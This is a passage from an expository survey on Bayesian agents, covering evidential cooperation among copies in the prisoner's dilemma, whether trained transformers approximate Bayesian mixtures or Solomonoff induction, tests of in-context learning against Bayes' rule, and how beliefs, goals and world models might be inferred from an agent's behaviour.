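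The prisoner's dilemma shows how coupling can change behaviour. Two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the repeated version that Meulemans and colleagues analyse, each agent cares only about the current round. Its prior gives weight α to the hypothesis that the other player is an identical copy, and the rest to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let β be the current probability of a copy, and p the probability that an unrelated player would cooperate this round. The expected rewards are

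cooperate: 2β + 2(1 − β)p
defect: 1 + 2(1 − β)p

Cooperating is therefore better once β exceeds 1/2. Now let two agents with the same prior play each other. Their policies are deterministic and identical, so they always make the same move, and each matching move is evidence that they are copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrelated policy would defect in the first round with probability 0.6, in both of the first two rounds with probability 0.4, in all of the first three with probability 0.3, and in every round forever with probability 0.2.

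| Rounds of mutual defection | Probability of this run from an unrelated policy | β if α = 0.25 | β if α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Without end | 0.2 | already cooperating | 0.47 |

The agents with α = 0.25 defect three times and then cooperate forever. Those with α = 0.15 never cooperate, because β never reaches 1/2. With α = 0 the prior is decoupled and the agent always defects. If the other player ever makes a different move, the probability of the copy hypothesis drops to zero and the agent goes back to defecting, so a player who merely imitates it can exploit it only once.

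A causal decision theorist would still defect, since the agent's move does not affect the other player's, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does. Defenders of evidential reasoning point out that copies who reason evidentially earn 2 each, while copies who reason causally earn 1 each. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule because it allows this cooperation, and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. These are reasons to study such agents, but they do not settle which theory of rational choice is correct.

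An agent with hypotheses about the environment alone can also learn to cooperate here if one of them is that the environment copies its current move. If that hypothesis has weight α, the same threshold applies. Such an agent falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an embedded agent has a better reason for a large α, because a program for a universe with two identical agents needs only one copy of the agent's code. They prove that the Solomonoff prior is coupled for every universal machine. This does not guarantee that α exceeds the threshold, which also depends on the prior probability of permanent defection.

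### Reasoning agents that settle into equilibrium

Kang asks whether agents built on language models would reach equilibrium without special training. Such agents do not reliably pick the best response to their forecasts, so Kang models them as posterior samplers, which apply Thompson sampling to hypotheses about their opponents' strategies. Kang proves that such agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game, on several assumptions:

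- Each agent gives positive weight to the strategies its opponents actually follow.
- Every agent sees all the moves.
- The game is not one in which every player does worse by committing to any fixed move than the worst its opponents could otherwise force on it. In matching pennies with a prize of 1, a player who randomises can expect 1/2, but an opponent who responds to a fixed move holds that player to 0. The theorem excludes games like this, but it covers the prisoner's dilemma.

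In the main theorem the agents also know their payoffs, but a second version lets them learn their payoffs from noisy private rewards. Kang avoids Nachbar's contradiction by requiring accurate forecasts and good responses only along the path that play takes, an approach that Thomas Norman developed in 2022. The first assumption, that the agents have a grain of truth, is still the demanding one. Kang assumes it, whereas the work on reflective oracles constructs a class that provides it.

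Agents that predict only the next move and respond to it come close to an equilibrium of a single round. They generally cannot sustain arrangements that depend on later rewards or punishments, such as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Kang tested this in five repeated games with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. The model played with no added procedure, with a prompt to predict the next move before acting, and with posterior sampling over whole strategies. The results matched what the theory predicts. However, the model always played against itself, with the same decision rule on both sides, so the results are weak evidence about agents from different developers, which was the case that motivated the work.

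## Do trained neural networks behave like these agents?

A neural network that predicts text learns in two ways. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions on a training set. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the network's predictions still depend on its input, so it can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

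The optimiser or the trained network could be Bayesian without the other being so. The optimiser's hypotheses would be the functions the network can compute, and its data would be the training set. The trained network's hypotheses would be the sources that might have produced the current text, and its data would be the text so far. The theoretical case for Bayesian behaviour is much stronger for the trained network.

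### Why log loss leads to the mixture

Suppose somebody trains a network on sequences of coin flips. For each sequence, they pick one of the three coins at random, the fair one half the time and each biased one a quarter of the time, and record its flips but not which coin it was. Training lowers the network's log loss on each next flip. Out of a million sequences, about 109,000 begin heads, heads, tails.

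| Coin | Sequences that begin heads, heads, tails | Of these, heads comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11,719 | 2,930 |
| 0.5 | 62,500 | 31,250 |
| 0.75 | 35,156 | 26,367 |
| All | 109,375 | 60,547 |

The network receives the same flips as input for each of these sequences, so it must give the same forecast p every time. Heads comes next in 55.4% of cases, so the average loss is −0.554 · log p − 0.446 · log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.554. The three-coin agent makes the same forecast after these flips. Its posterior probabilities for the coins are their shares of the middle column, 0.107, 0.571 and 0.321. Minimizing the network's loss doesn't require programming Bayes' rule into it or labeling the coins.

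The general argument is just as short. Let each task ν appear in training with frequency w(ν). The training sequences as a whole then come from the mixture ξ, the average of the tasks weighted by these frequencies. For any predictor ρ,

expected loss of ρ = expected loss of ξ + KL(ξ ‖ ρ)

The divergence is zero only if ρ makes the same forecasts as ξ, so only the Bayesian mixture minimises the training loss. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses this identity to measure how far a trained network falls short of the mixture. Researchers say such a network performs amortised inference, because the heavy computation happens during training and each later forecast takes a single pass through the network.

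Here the hypothesis class is the set of tasks that occur in the training data, and the prior is how often each occurs. The argument also assumes a network that can represent the mixture, an optimiser that finds the minimum, and enough data to make the measured loss accurate. It concerns only forecasts, so a network could arrive at 0.554 by counting heads and tails and looking up the answer, without storing a weight for any coin. Feder and Urbanke suggest that transformers do something similar. Attention, the mechanism that selects relevant earlier symbols, would gather the counts, and other layers would turn them into a forecast suited to the prior.

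### Training on random programs

If the training tasks determine a network's prior, then training it on the output of random programs should produce an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues first tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They wrote a small universal programming language with seven instructions, generated random programs, and ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, keeping at most 256 symbols of output. They then trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences.

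Nobody can calculate the ideal forecasts for such data, so the researchers compared the networks' losses with an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, which they calculated from the prior probability of a shortened version of the program that generated each sequence. Every kind of network had a loss below this bound, and larger networks did better. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ideal predictor adds up the weights of all the programs that print a sequence, so its loss would normally be below the bound too.

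A second experiment used data from random prediction suffix trees, for which the context tree weighting algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture. Across 6,000 test sequences, the largest transformers and the largest LSTMs both matched the algorithm's regret. LSTMs are an older design that reads symbols one at a time into a fixed-size memory. When the test sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of the 256 used in training, the transformers predicted poorly and the LSTMs predicted best.

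The transformers trained on random programs also gained a little accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks outside their training, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Ebtekar and colleagues mention two follow-ups from 2026. Cowsik and colleagues let the generator of random programs evolve alongside the network, and Shaw and colleagues trained a network to approximate the minimum description length principle, which selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

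Ebtekar and colleagues caution that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, training sequences do not constrain what a network does on inputs it has never seen, even if the sequences come from a universal prior. If the network does well on those inputs, this must be partly because of a bias it had before training. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that any good general predictor exploits statistical regularities, so low log loss does not establish that a model weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length.

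Another limit would remain even with more training. When running time and program length are bounded, the training target is a computable mixture, so Putnam's construction yields a simple rule for generating a sequence that the mixture fails to predict. Young describes the ideal version of this kind of training, a mixture over universal machines, and concedes that it is as incomputable as Solomonoff induction.

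### When the network only comes close

Real networks do not reach the minimum of the training loss exactly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out how much of the Bayesian guarantee still holds. Let η be KL(ξ ‖ ρ), the expected extra loss, in bits, of the network ρ over a whole sequence compared with the mixture ξ. Averaged over tasks in proportion to their training weights, the network's extra loss relative to exact Bayesian prediction is exactly η.

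For a single task μ the guarantee is far weaker. The network's expected regret against the true task satisfies

KL(μ ‖ ρ) ≤ 1.58 · ( log(1/w(μ)) + η/w(μ) )

For the exact mixture, the limit is log(1/w(μ)) alone. For a task with a weight of 1/1000 and a gap of 0.1 bits, the first term in the brackets is about 10 bits and the second is 0.1 × 1000 = 100 bits.

Li and Teng prove that the second term is unavoidable, and their construction shows how the damage can hide:

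1. Take a task that always produces the same binary sequence, and suppose the mixture gives the opening of that sequence a probability of 1/1000.
2. Copy the mixture's forecasts everywhere except at the next 100 steps along that sequence. There, forecast each bit with probability 1/2.
3. In training, a sequence reaches each altered forecast with probability at most 1/1000, and the alteration costs at most one bit on average when it does. The total gap is at most 0.1 bits.
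4. In the rare task itself, every run passes through all 100 altered forecasts and loses one bit at each.

A loss of 100 bits on one task in a thousand raises the average by only 0.1 bits, so it would barely affect the result of a test that samples tasks at the training frequencies. Under a universal prior, a task of complexity K has weight about 2⁻ᴷ, so a predictor with an average gap of η can have an excess loss of order η · 2ᴷ on that task. For K = 20 and a gap of 0.1, that is about 100,000. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order are possible for infinitely many computable tasks. Their theorem is about the worst predictor with a given gap, and does not show that ordinary training produces such errors.

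They also cover cases in between, where the tasks in use differ in frequency from those in training. Suppose no task is more than C times as common in use as it was in training. They score forecasts by squared error, the squared differences between forecast and true probabilities, added up over all symbols and steps. The average error then exceeds that of a mixture built for the new frequencies by at most

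ln 2 · ( √(log C) + √(C · η) )²

The table gives this limit for a gap of 0.1 bits. For comparison, guessing 1/2 for a bit that is certain adds an error of 0.5.

| C, the largest increase in a task's frequency | Limit on average excess squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.07 |
| 10 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 120 |

A developer can use this result to protect a rare but important family of tasks. If the family makes up one training sequence in a thousand, the last row applies to its average error. If the developer raises its share to one in ten, the second row applies instead, provided the network still reaches the same gap. The same reasoning supports mixing old training data into fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to new tasks, because the old tasks then remain a substantial share of the training data.

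Under the theorem, the choice of universal machine is also a bigger problem than in exact Solomonoff induction, where switching to a machine with a c-bit interpreter increases the loss by at most about c bits. For an approximate predictor, C can be as large as 4ᶜ, which is about a million for a ten-bit interpreter. The limit is still finite but may be too large to be useful.

A network trained on a finite dataset can give probability zero to something absent from that dataset, which makes the expected KL gap infinite. Li and Teng show that the squared-error results still hold, with an extra term that shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. They assume that test sequences are no longer than training sequences and leave longer ones as an open problem.

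### Testing in-context learning against Bayes

In 2022 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that language models learn in context by inferring which hidden concept generated the prompt. Given a list of countries and their capitals, for example, a model would assign more probability to concepts that produce such lists. According to Feder and Urbanke's summary, the analysis treats training text as a mixture of these concepts, and its guarantees hold in the limit for an artificial text generator that moves between hidden states.

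In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression problems, where each task is a hidden rule that relates inputs to a number. They varied the number of different training tasks but kept the total number of sequences fixed. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's errors closely tracked those of a Bayesian agent whose hypothesis class contained exactly the training tasks, and it could not solve new ones. With many more tasks, its predictions diverged from that agent's and it did solve new ones. For a smaller transformer, the change came at about 2,900 tasks, above which it learned much as if it had trained on an endless supply of different tasks.

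An exact Bayesian whose prior covers only the training tasks gives every new task zero weight and can never learn it. The network can learn new tasks only because it does not minimise the training loss perfectly. Its behaviour is non-Bayesian relative to the training tasks, though it may still resemble that of a Bayesian with a broader prior. That broader prior must come at least partly from the architecture or the optimiser, because the training loss is lower under the narrow one.

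*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) studies general-purpose language models, for which nobody can compute the right mixture. It relies instead on the martingale property, which holds for any Bayesian agent that treats the data as exchangeable. Such an agent must give the same forecast for the next observation as for a much later one, as long as it has seen nothing in between. After heads, heads, tails, for example, the three-coin agent gives heads a probability of 0.554 on both flip 4 and flip 100.

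The researchers showed models 50 simulated coin flips, had them generate either 25 or 100 more, and checked whether the share of heads drifted further than it would for a Bayesian. They used coin biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The models came from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families, up to GPT-4, and are all now several generations old.

- On the runs of 25 flips, most models stayed within the 95% range of a Bayesian reference. GPT-4 was the main exception.
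- On the runs of 100 flips, departures were more frequent.
- With 100 numbers from a normal distribution in place of coin flips, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test.
- When the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses, both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, failed.

Falck and colleagues also measured how fast each model's uncertainty about the coin shrank as it saw more flips. The uncertainty shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule implies for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the rate Bayes' rule implies. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

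They point out that long runs are a harsh test. If a model has a 1% chance of going astray at each step, its chance of doing so at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. An agent can also follow Bayes' rule exactly and still fail. For example, the three-coin agent could have a fourth hypothesis, with weight 0.1, that the flips strictly alternate, starting with heads. After heads, tails, heads, tails, this hypothesis would have 69% of the weight, and the agent would give heads a probability of 0.85 on the fifth flip and 0.15 on the sixth. Order matters in most text, so it is reasonable for a model trained on text to give weight to such hypotheses. But 50 random flips should eliminate most of them, so this can explain small departures better than large ones. Papamarkou and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which changes to the prompt and the sampling procedure reduced the violations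 but did not eliminate them.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that tests on natural language cannot distinguish Bayesian computation from learned rules of thumb, because the correct posterior is unknown. It instead uses artificial tasks with a known posterior and too many possible cases to memorise. Feder and Urbanke take a similar approach and add predictions about unfamiliar situations. They trained small transformers on several artificial sources and compared them, in bits, with an exact Bayesian that had the right hypothesis class and prior.

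In one source, each token stands for a pair of symbols, and each symbol depends only on its own predecessor. After training, the researchers shuffled the token labels so that the pairs no longer behaved this way. In another test, they changed the rules for both symbols after 256 tokens. In a third, they measured how much a model gains from the order of tokens, as opposed to their frequencies. A simpler test in the table measured how much a model gains over 256 coin flips if every coin it trained on had a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, rather than biases spread evenly between 0 and 1.

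| Quantity, in bits | Bayesian reference | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Total saving from the narrower coin prior | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Regret per token after 1,024 shuffled tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Extra regret per token after both rules change | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Saving per token from token order, after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

The second row is the most informative because it shows a transformer failing in the same way as a Bayesian. With shuffled labels, no hypothesis in the class is true, and the Bayesian's regret approaches a fixed level that more data cannot reduce. The transformer's regret, with its parameters fixed, stays at almost the same level. The third row is less decisive. A Bayesian's regret is twice as large when both rules change as when only one does, but Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that handles the two symbols separately and in the same way would show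 this doubling.

Hidden structure was harder to learn. When the labels assigned to pairs changed between sequences, two-layer transformers had a regret of about 0.14 bits per token after 1,024 tokens, slightly worse than a Bayesian agent that did not model the pairs. Eight-layer transformers trained on four times as much data had a regret of 0.040, compared with 0.038 for the Bayesian agent that did model the pairs.

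The largest models came within 0.01 bits per token of the Bayesian reference. A gap of 0.01 bits per token adds up to about 10 bits over 1,024 tokens, a hundred times the gap in Li and Teng's example. With a gap that large, their bound would guarantee nothing useful for a task with a weight of 1/1000. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that the sources were artificial, that the models had at most 26 million parameters, and that agreement in loss does not show that a network computes a posterior.

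*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes how Reuter and colleagues trained transformers to output a posterior directly. Given a dataset, the transformers produce samples of the hidden quantities behind it. On several standard statistical models, these samples often matched those from slow but accurate methods, and the results often held up when the test data differed somewhat from the training data.

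*Universal priors* (2026) reinterprets the failure on long sequences. It studies transformers that estimate many related quantities at once and have to work out the prior from the data. On inputs of the length used in training, their estimates were very close to the Bayesian ones. On longer inputs, they closely matched a tempered update whose power was the training length divided by the test length. A model trained on sequences of 100 observations and given 400 would count each as a quarter of an observation. Its confidence would not rise above the level that 100 observations justify, however many it received.

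### Is training itself Bayesian?

Feder and Urbanke distinguish two kinds of loss that come from not knowing the truth. The first arises when the trained network predicts a sequence, because the source that generated it is unknown. The second arises across training sequences, because the optimiser has to find the mixture. The size of this second loss depends on the prior built into the architecture.

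That prior comes from the random parameters that training starts with. For example, a single artificial neuron with two inputs, x and y, that are each 0 or 1 might output 1 if ax + by + c is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If each of its three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them output 0 for every input, four output 1 for every input, and the other 11 each compute a different function. Choosing a setting uniformly at random therefore makes some functions much more likely than others.

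Suppose the training data show an output of 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0). Fifteen settings fit these data, and twelve of them always output 0. Drawing settings at random until one fits would therefore produce that constant function 80% of the time. This procedure samples exactly from a Bayesian posterior in which the likelihood is 1 for functions that fit and 0 for the rest. Under this posterior, the probability of an output of 1 at (1, 1) is 2/15, or about 0.13. With a prior that weights all 16 possible functions equally, it would be 1/2.

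Real training follows the slope of the loss instead of drawing at random. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Chris Mingard and colleagues asked whether stochastic gradient descent finds each function about as often as random drawing does. They estimated both probabilities for several networks and datasets and found them strongly correlated. The posterior strongly favoured simple functions that also made few errors on new data.

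In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues trained networks on yes-or-no functions of a few bits and varied the prior by changing how the networks were initialized. Combining each prior with an estimate of the likelihood accurately predicted which functions gradient descent would find. The number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, and in the networks that learned well, the prior favored simple functions just strongly enough to cancel this growth. Networks initialized in a more chaotic state lacked this preference, so not every neural network has it.

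Ebtekar and colleagues cite related evidence from Buzaglo and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that in a wide network, an unusually large share of parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. This helps explain why, in experiments, networks found by random search did well on new data. A narrow network is closely related to a short program, but they are not the same. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it unsettled whether this bias towards functions that narrow networks can compute extends to all short programs, and what it means for the optimisers people use in practice.

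There are other reasons to be cautious about the claim that training samples from a posterior. The probabilities in the 2021 study vary enormously between functions, so the overall correlation can be strong even if the errors for individual functions are large. For big networks, researchers have to estimate the posterior itself, because they can't draw settings at random until one fits. The cold posterior effect also casts some doubt on the claim, because an ordinarily trained image classifier outperformed the average of many samples from the posterior.

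Even if training were a perfect sampler, the trained network would not predict like the mixture, because each run produces one function and the mixture averages over all of them. In the neuron example, 13 runs in 15 would produce a network that predicts a 0 at (1, 1) with certainty, although the posterior probability of a 1 there is 13%. Deriving an optimiser from Bayes' rule does not change this, since the derivation may discard the uncertainty.

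### A Bayesian coordinator for models that are not Bayesian

Papamarkou and colleagues, who proposed the Bayesian controller discussed earlier, conclude from these mixed results that the system coordinating language models should act consistently with Bayesian reasoning, because it has to decide which tool to call, when to stop and when to ask a person. They think making the models themselves fully Bayesian takes too much computation for now.

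A model's probabilities are a poor guide to these decisions because they concern the next word. A model may spread probability over many phrasings of one answer even though the answer is not in doubt, or give a word high probability while the outcome of the task is still uncertain. The controller therefore keeps its own posterior over a few quantities that matter, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. It treats each model's output as an observation, with a likelihood calibrated against measured results.

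The controller then buys another observation only if the expected benefit exceeds the price. Suppose, with invented values, that releasing good code is worth 10, releasing bad code is worth −20, and holding code back is worth 0. In the earlier example, one approval raised the probability that the code is good to 0.75, so releasing it has an expected value of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5. A second, independent checker of the same quality would approve with probability 0.75, and its approval would raise the expected value of releasing the code to 7. If it rejected the code, the controller would hold it back, for a value of 0. The expected value with the check is therefore 0.75 × 7 = 5.25, which is 2.75 more than without it, so the check is worth buying at any price below 2.75. A second checker that always repeated the first one's verdict would add no value.

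Sceptics can reply that prompts and fixed workflows already coordinate models well, or that reinforcement learning can train a controller without an explicit posterior. Papamarkou and colleagues grant that there is little evidence today's systems perform worse without a Bayesian layer, particularly on short tasks where mistakes are easy to correct. They expect such a layer to help in longer tasks with higher stakes and more tools. Their examples are sketches of possible designs, so the obvious next test is to compare these designs with ordinary prompting on such tasks.

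## Can the components be read off a system's behaviour?

A network may make exactly the same forecasts as a Bayesian mixture, but this does not show which hypotheses and weights, if any, produce them. Two agents can agree on every forecast even if their hypothesis classes share no hypotheses.

One agent considers every coin bias between 0 and 1 and starts with a flat prior, so its forecasts follow Laplace's rule of succession. The other has a single hypothesis, a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black, and whoever draws a ball puts it back with another of the same colour. Red stands for heads. After k heads in n draws, the urn holds k + 1 red balls out of n + 2, so the probability that the next ball is red is (k + 1)/(n + 2), the same as Laplace's rule gives.

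Both agents assign heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and they also assign equal probabilities to every longer sequence. But the flat-prior agent shifts weight between possible biases after every flip, while the urn agent has only one hypothesis, whose weight stays at 1. Universal priors have a similar ambiguity, since machines fed fair coin flips yield the same set of Solomonoff predictors as machines fed biased ones.

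An intervention could distinguish the two agents. Suppose each learns that somebody chose the first result deliberately, by turning the coin to heads or by picking out a red ball and adding another red one. A coin turned by hand gives no information about its bias, so the flat-prior agent should still forecast 0.5. The urn now holds two red balls and one black one, so the urn agent should forecast 2/3. This test works only if the agents' hypotheses cover interventions, because a hypothesis that only assigns probabilities to sequences makes no prediction here.

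Looking inside the agents may not help, because either could run on two counters, one for heads and one for tails. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, assign a belief to each internal state of such a machine. They call the assignment consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's belief is the Bayesian update of the old one. A machine with two counters has a consistent interpretation as an agent inferring an unknown bias. They suggest that it can also inherit one from a simpler machine, which stores only the difference between the counts and is interpreted as an agent deciding between two particular biases. If those biases are 0.25 and 0.75, with equal prior weights, two heads and one tail give a forecast of 0.625, compared with 0.6 under the flat prior. A printed forecast would therefore rule out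 one of these interpretations, but the counters alone do not. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, in which its beliefs never change.

Finding a separate stored number for each bias would be better internal evidence, especially if changing one of them changed the forecasts as Bayes' rule predicts.

### Bets reveal beliefs and values together

Choices raise a further problem. Suppose Ann thinks heads and tails equally likely, but a dollar is worth twice as much to her if the coin lands heads. Ben gives heads a probability of 2/3 and values every dollar equally. A bet that pays x dollars on heads and y on tails is worth

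Ann: 1/2 · 2x + 1/2 · y = x + y/2

Ben: 2/3 · x + 1/3 · y = 2/3 · (x + y/2)

Ben's figure is always two thirds of Ann's, so they rank all bets in the same order. For example, both prefer $10 on heads to $15 on tails, and both are indifferent between $10 on heads and $20 on tails. Any agent that maximises expected value will rank bets in the same order if we multiply the value of payoffs in one state of the world by any positive number, divide that state's probability by the same number, and then rescale all the probabilities so they sum to 1.

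Ann and Ben still bet alike after they see new evidence, so watching them learn does not tell them apart. If a witness gives a report that is three times as likely under heads as under tails, Ann's probability for heads rises to 3/4 and Ben's to 6/7. Ann's winnings count double if the coin lands heads, so she weighs a dollar on heads against a dollar on tails by 3/4 × 2 to 1/4, which is six to one. Ben's weights are also six to one. Paying them for accurate forecasts does not tell them apart either. Under a payment based on log loss, the doubling means that Ann does best before the witness's report by reporting 2/3, which is Ben's probability at that point.

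An observer could assume that a payoff is worth the same in every state. Savage's theorem relies on an assumption of this kind to derive unique probabilities. Information beyond behaviour can also help. If Ann were a machine trained to minimise log loss on a fair coin, 1/2 would be the more plausible belief. Finding a quantity inside her that equalled 1/2 and fed into many decisions with different stakes would also be evidence that she believes 1/2.

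In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) cite Daniel Hausman's argument that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows the chooser's beliefs, and that inferring the beliefs requires knowing something about the preferences. They therefore attribute beliefs and preferences together. They describe an agent using an environment that also produces a hidden success signal, and an agent fits the description if its behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success.

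### When is a system an agent at all?

The "intentional stance" in their title is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasts it with the physical stance, which predicts a system from the laws of physics and the system's make-up. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola.

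In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayes' rule to choose whether to treat a system as a device or an agent. They build one mixture of devices, which map inputs directly to outputs, and one of agents, which pursue goals. They give each mixture a prior probability of 1/2 and update these probabilities on the system's observed behaviour.

The test system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device picks each move based on its previous move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. The table shows the results converted into bits. Since the two mixtures start with equal probability, each bit of difference doubles the odds.

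| Movement | Log loss as a device | Log loss as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | Device, narrowly |

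The result in the fifth row depends on letting agents change goals. If each agent must keep one goal, the loss rises from 44 bits to 133, and the same trajectory looks like a device's. The random walk gets a 92% probability of being a device, although neither mixture describes it well. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's prior. They also note a difficulty with letting the class of devices include every program. That class would contain an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device would never take more than a fixed number of extra bits.

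McGregor and colleagues prove that optimality alone cannot distinguish agents from other systems. Every system is optimal for some environment and goal, and every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for at least one such pair. One can construct such an environment by making success impossible after any departure from what the system actually does. AIXI's dogmatic prior uses much the same penalty. McGregor and colleagues regard the result as a challenge for attempts to detect agency from behaviour. The comparison of agents and devices avoids this problem only because the observer's prior limits the possible goals to four balloons or, in the general version, makes contrived goals improbable.

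Their framework also shows that behaviour does not determine the update rule. Suppose an agent wants at least one success and never learns whether it has had one. With probability 0.9, it succeeds on its first step and enters room X. Otherwise it fails and enters room Y, which looks the same. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. The agent should choose B, because a second success in X would add nothing. An observer who thought the agent wanted only future success would conclude that it believed it was in Y, although its observations make X nine times as probable.

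An observer can consistently describe the agent as updating on its observations and also on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, which McGregor and colleagues call value-laden filtering. The observer can instead redefine the environment so that success can occur only once, and then attribute ordinary Bayesian updating to the agent. Both accounts fit the same behaviour. If the agent has limited memory, even value-laden filtering can fail to fit. For example, a driver who cannot remember which exits have passed may do best by turning off at random, and no attribution that uses value-laden filtering fits that policy.

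### A thermostat's beliefs, and a doorstop's

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that a good regulator, meaning anything that reliably keeps a system in a desired condition, must be a model of what it regulates, but their theorem proved less than this. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that holds for every regulator in its deterministic setting, by changing what counts as having a model.

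A thermostat illustrates the construction. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 22 degrees and on at 18. The room stays between 18 and 22 degrees forever if it starts between 18 and 21 with the heater on, or between 19 and 22 with the heater off. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 19 and 22. These beliefs update consistently as the thermostat switches, provided that the thermostat is allowed to forget information it no longer needs.

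The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and so can be interpreted as having only one belief, that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues accept this result but call the model trivial, because nothing in it depends on what happens to the doorstop. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a way to measure where a system falls between the two. They hold that the choice of interpretation is partly up to the observer, but that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

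### Recovering a world model from a policy

A capable agent's behaviour can reveal more if the observer knows its goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can recover this knowledge from its policy. Their theorem has three main conditions:

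- The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent takes a goal as an input and responds deterministically. A goal may combine alternatives, each a sequence of up to n subgoals.
- For every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

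The observer offers the agent choices between two bets on the environment. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a door succeeds with probability 0.3. The observer asks it either to signal with one action and then succeed at most k times in 20 attempts, or to signal with another action and then succeed more than k times. A perfect agent picks the more probable result, so it chooses "more than k" up to k = 5 and "at most k" from k = 6 onwards. From this switch, the observer can infer that the true probability lies between about 0.28 and 0.33. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition table.

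If P is the true probability of a transition, the theorem bounds the error of the estimate by

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and n = 101, the limit is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that achieves only half the best success rate. For a transition with probability 0.001, a perfect agent's limit is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so the agent need not have learned about such rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned anything about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of them from the policy of such an agent, when it is optimal.

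A simplified procedure was also tested on agents trained in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The procedure avoids the problem of Ann and Ben because the observer sets the goal and assumes the agent is good at achieving it. It recovers the environment's true dynamics, which may differ from the agent's own model of them. If the observer instead assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible by its own model, the same procedure recovers that model. Neither version recovers the hypothesis class or the prior, because an agent that began with a million hypotheses and learned the right one could have the same policy as an agent whose designer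 programmed in the right transition table. Richens and colleagues also stress that, although the policy encodes a model, the agent may not use it to plan.

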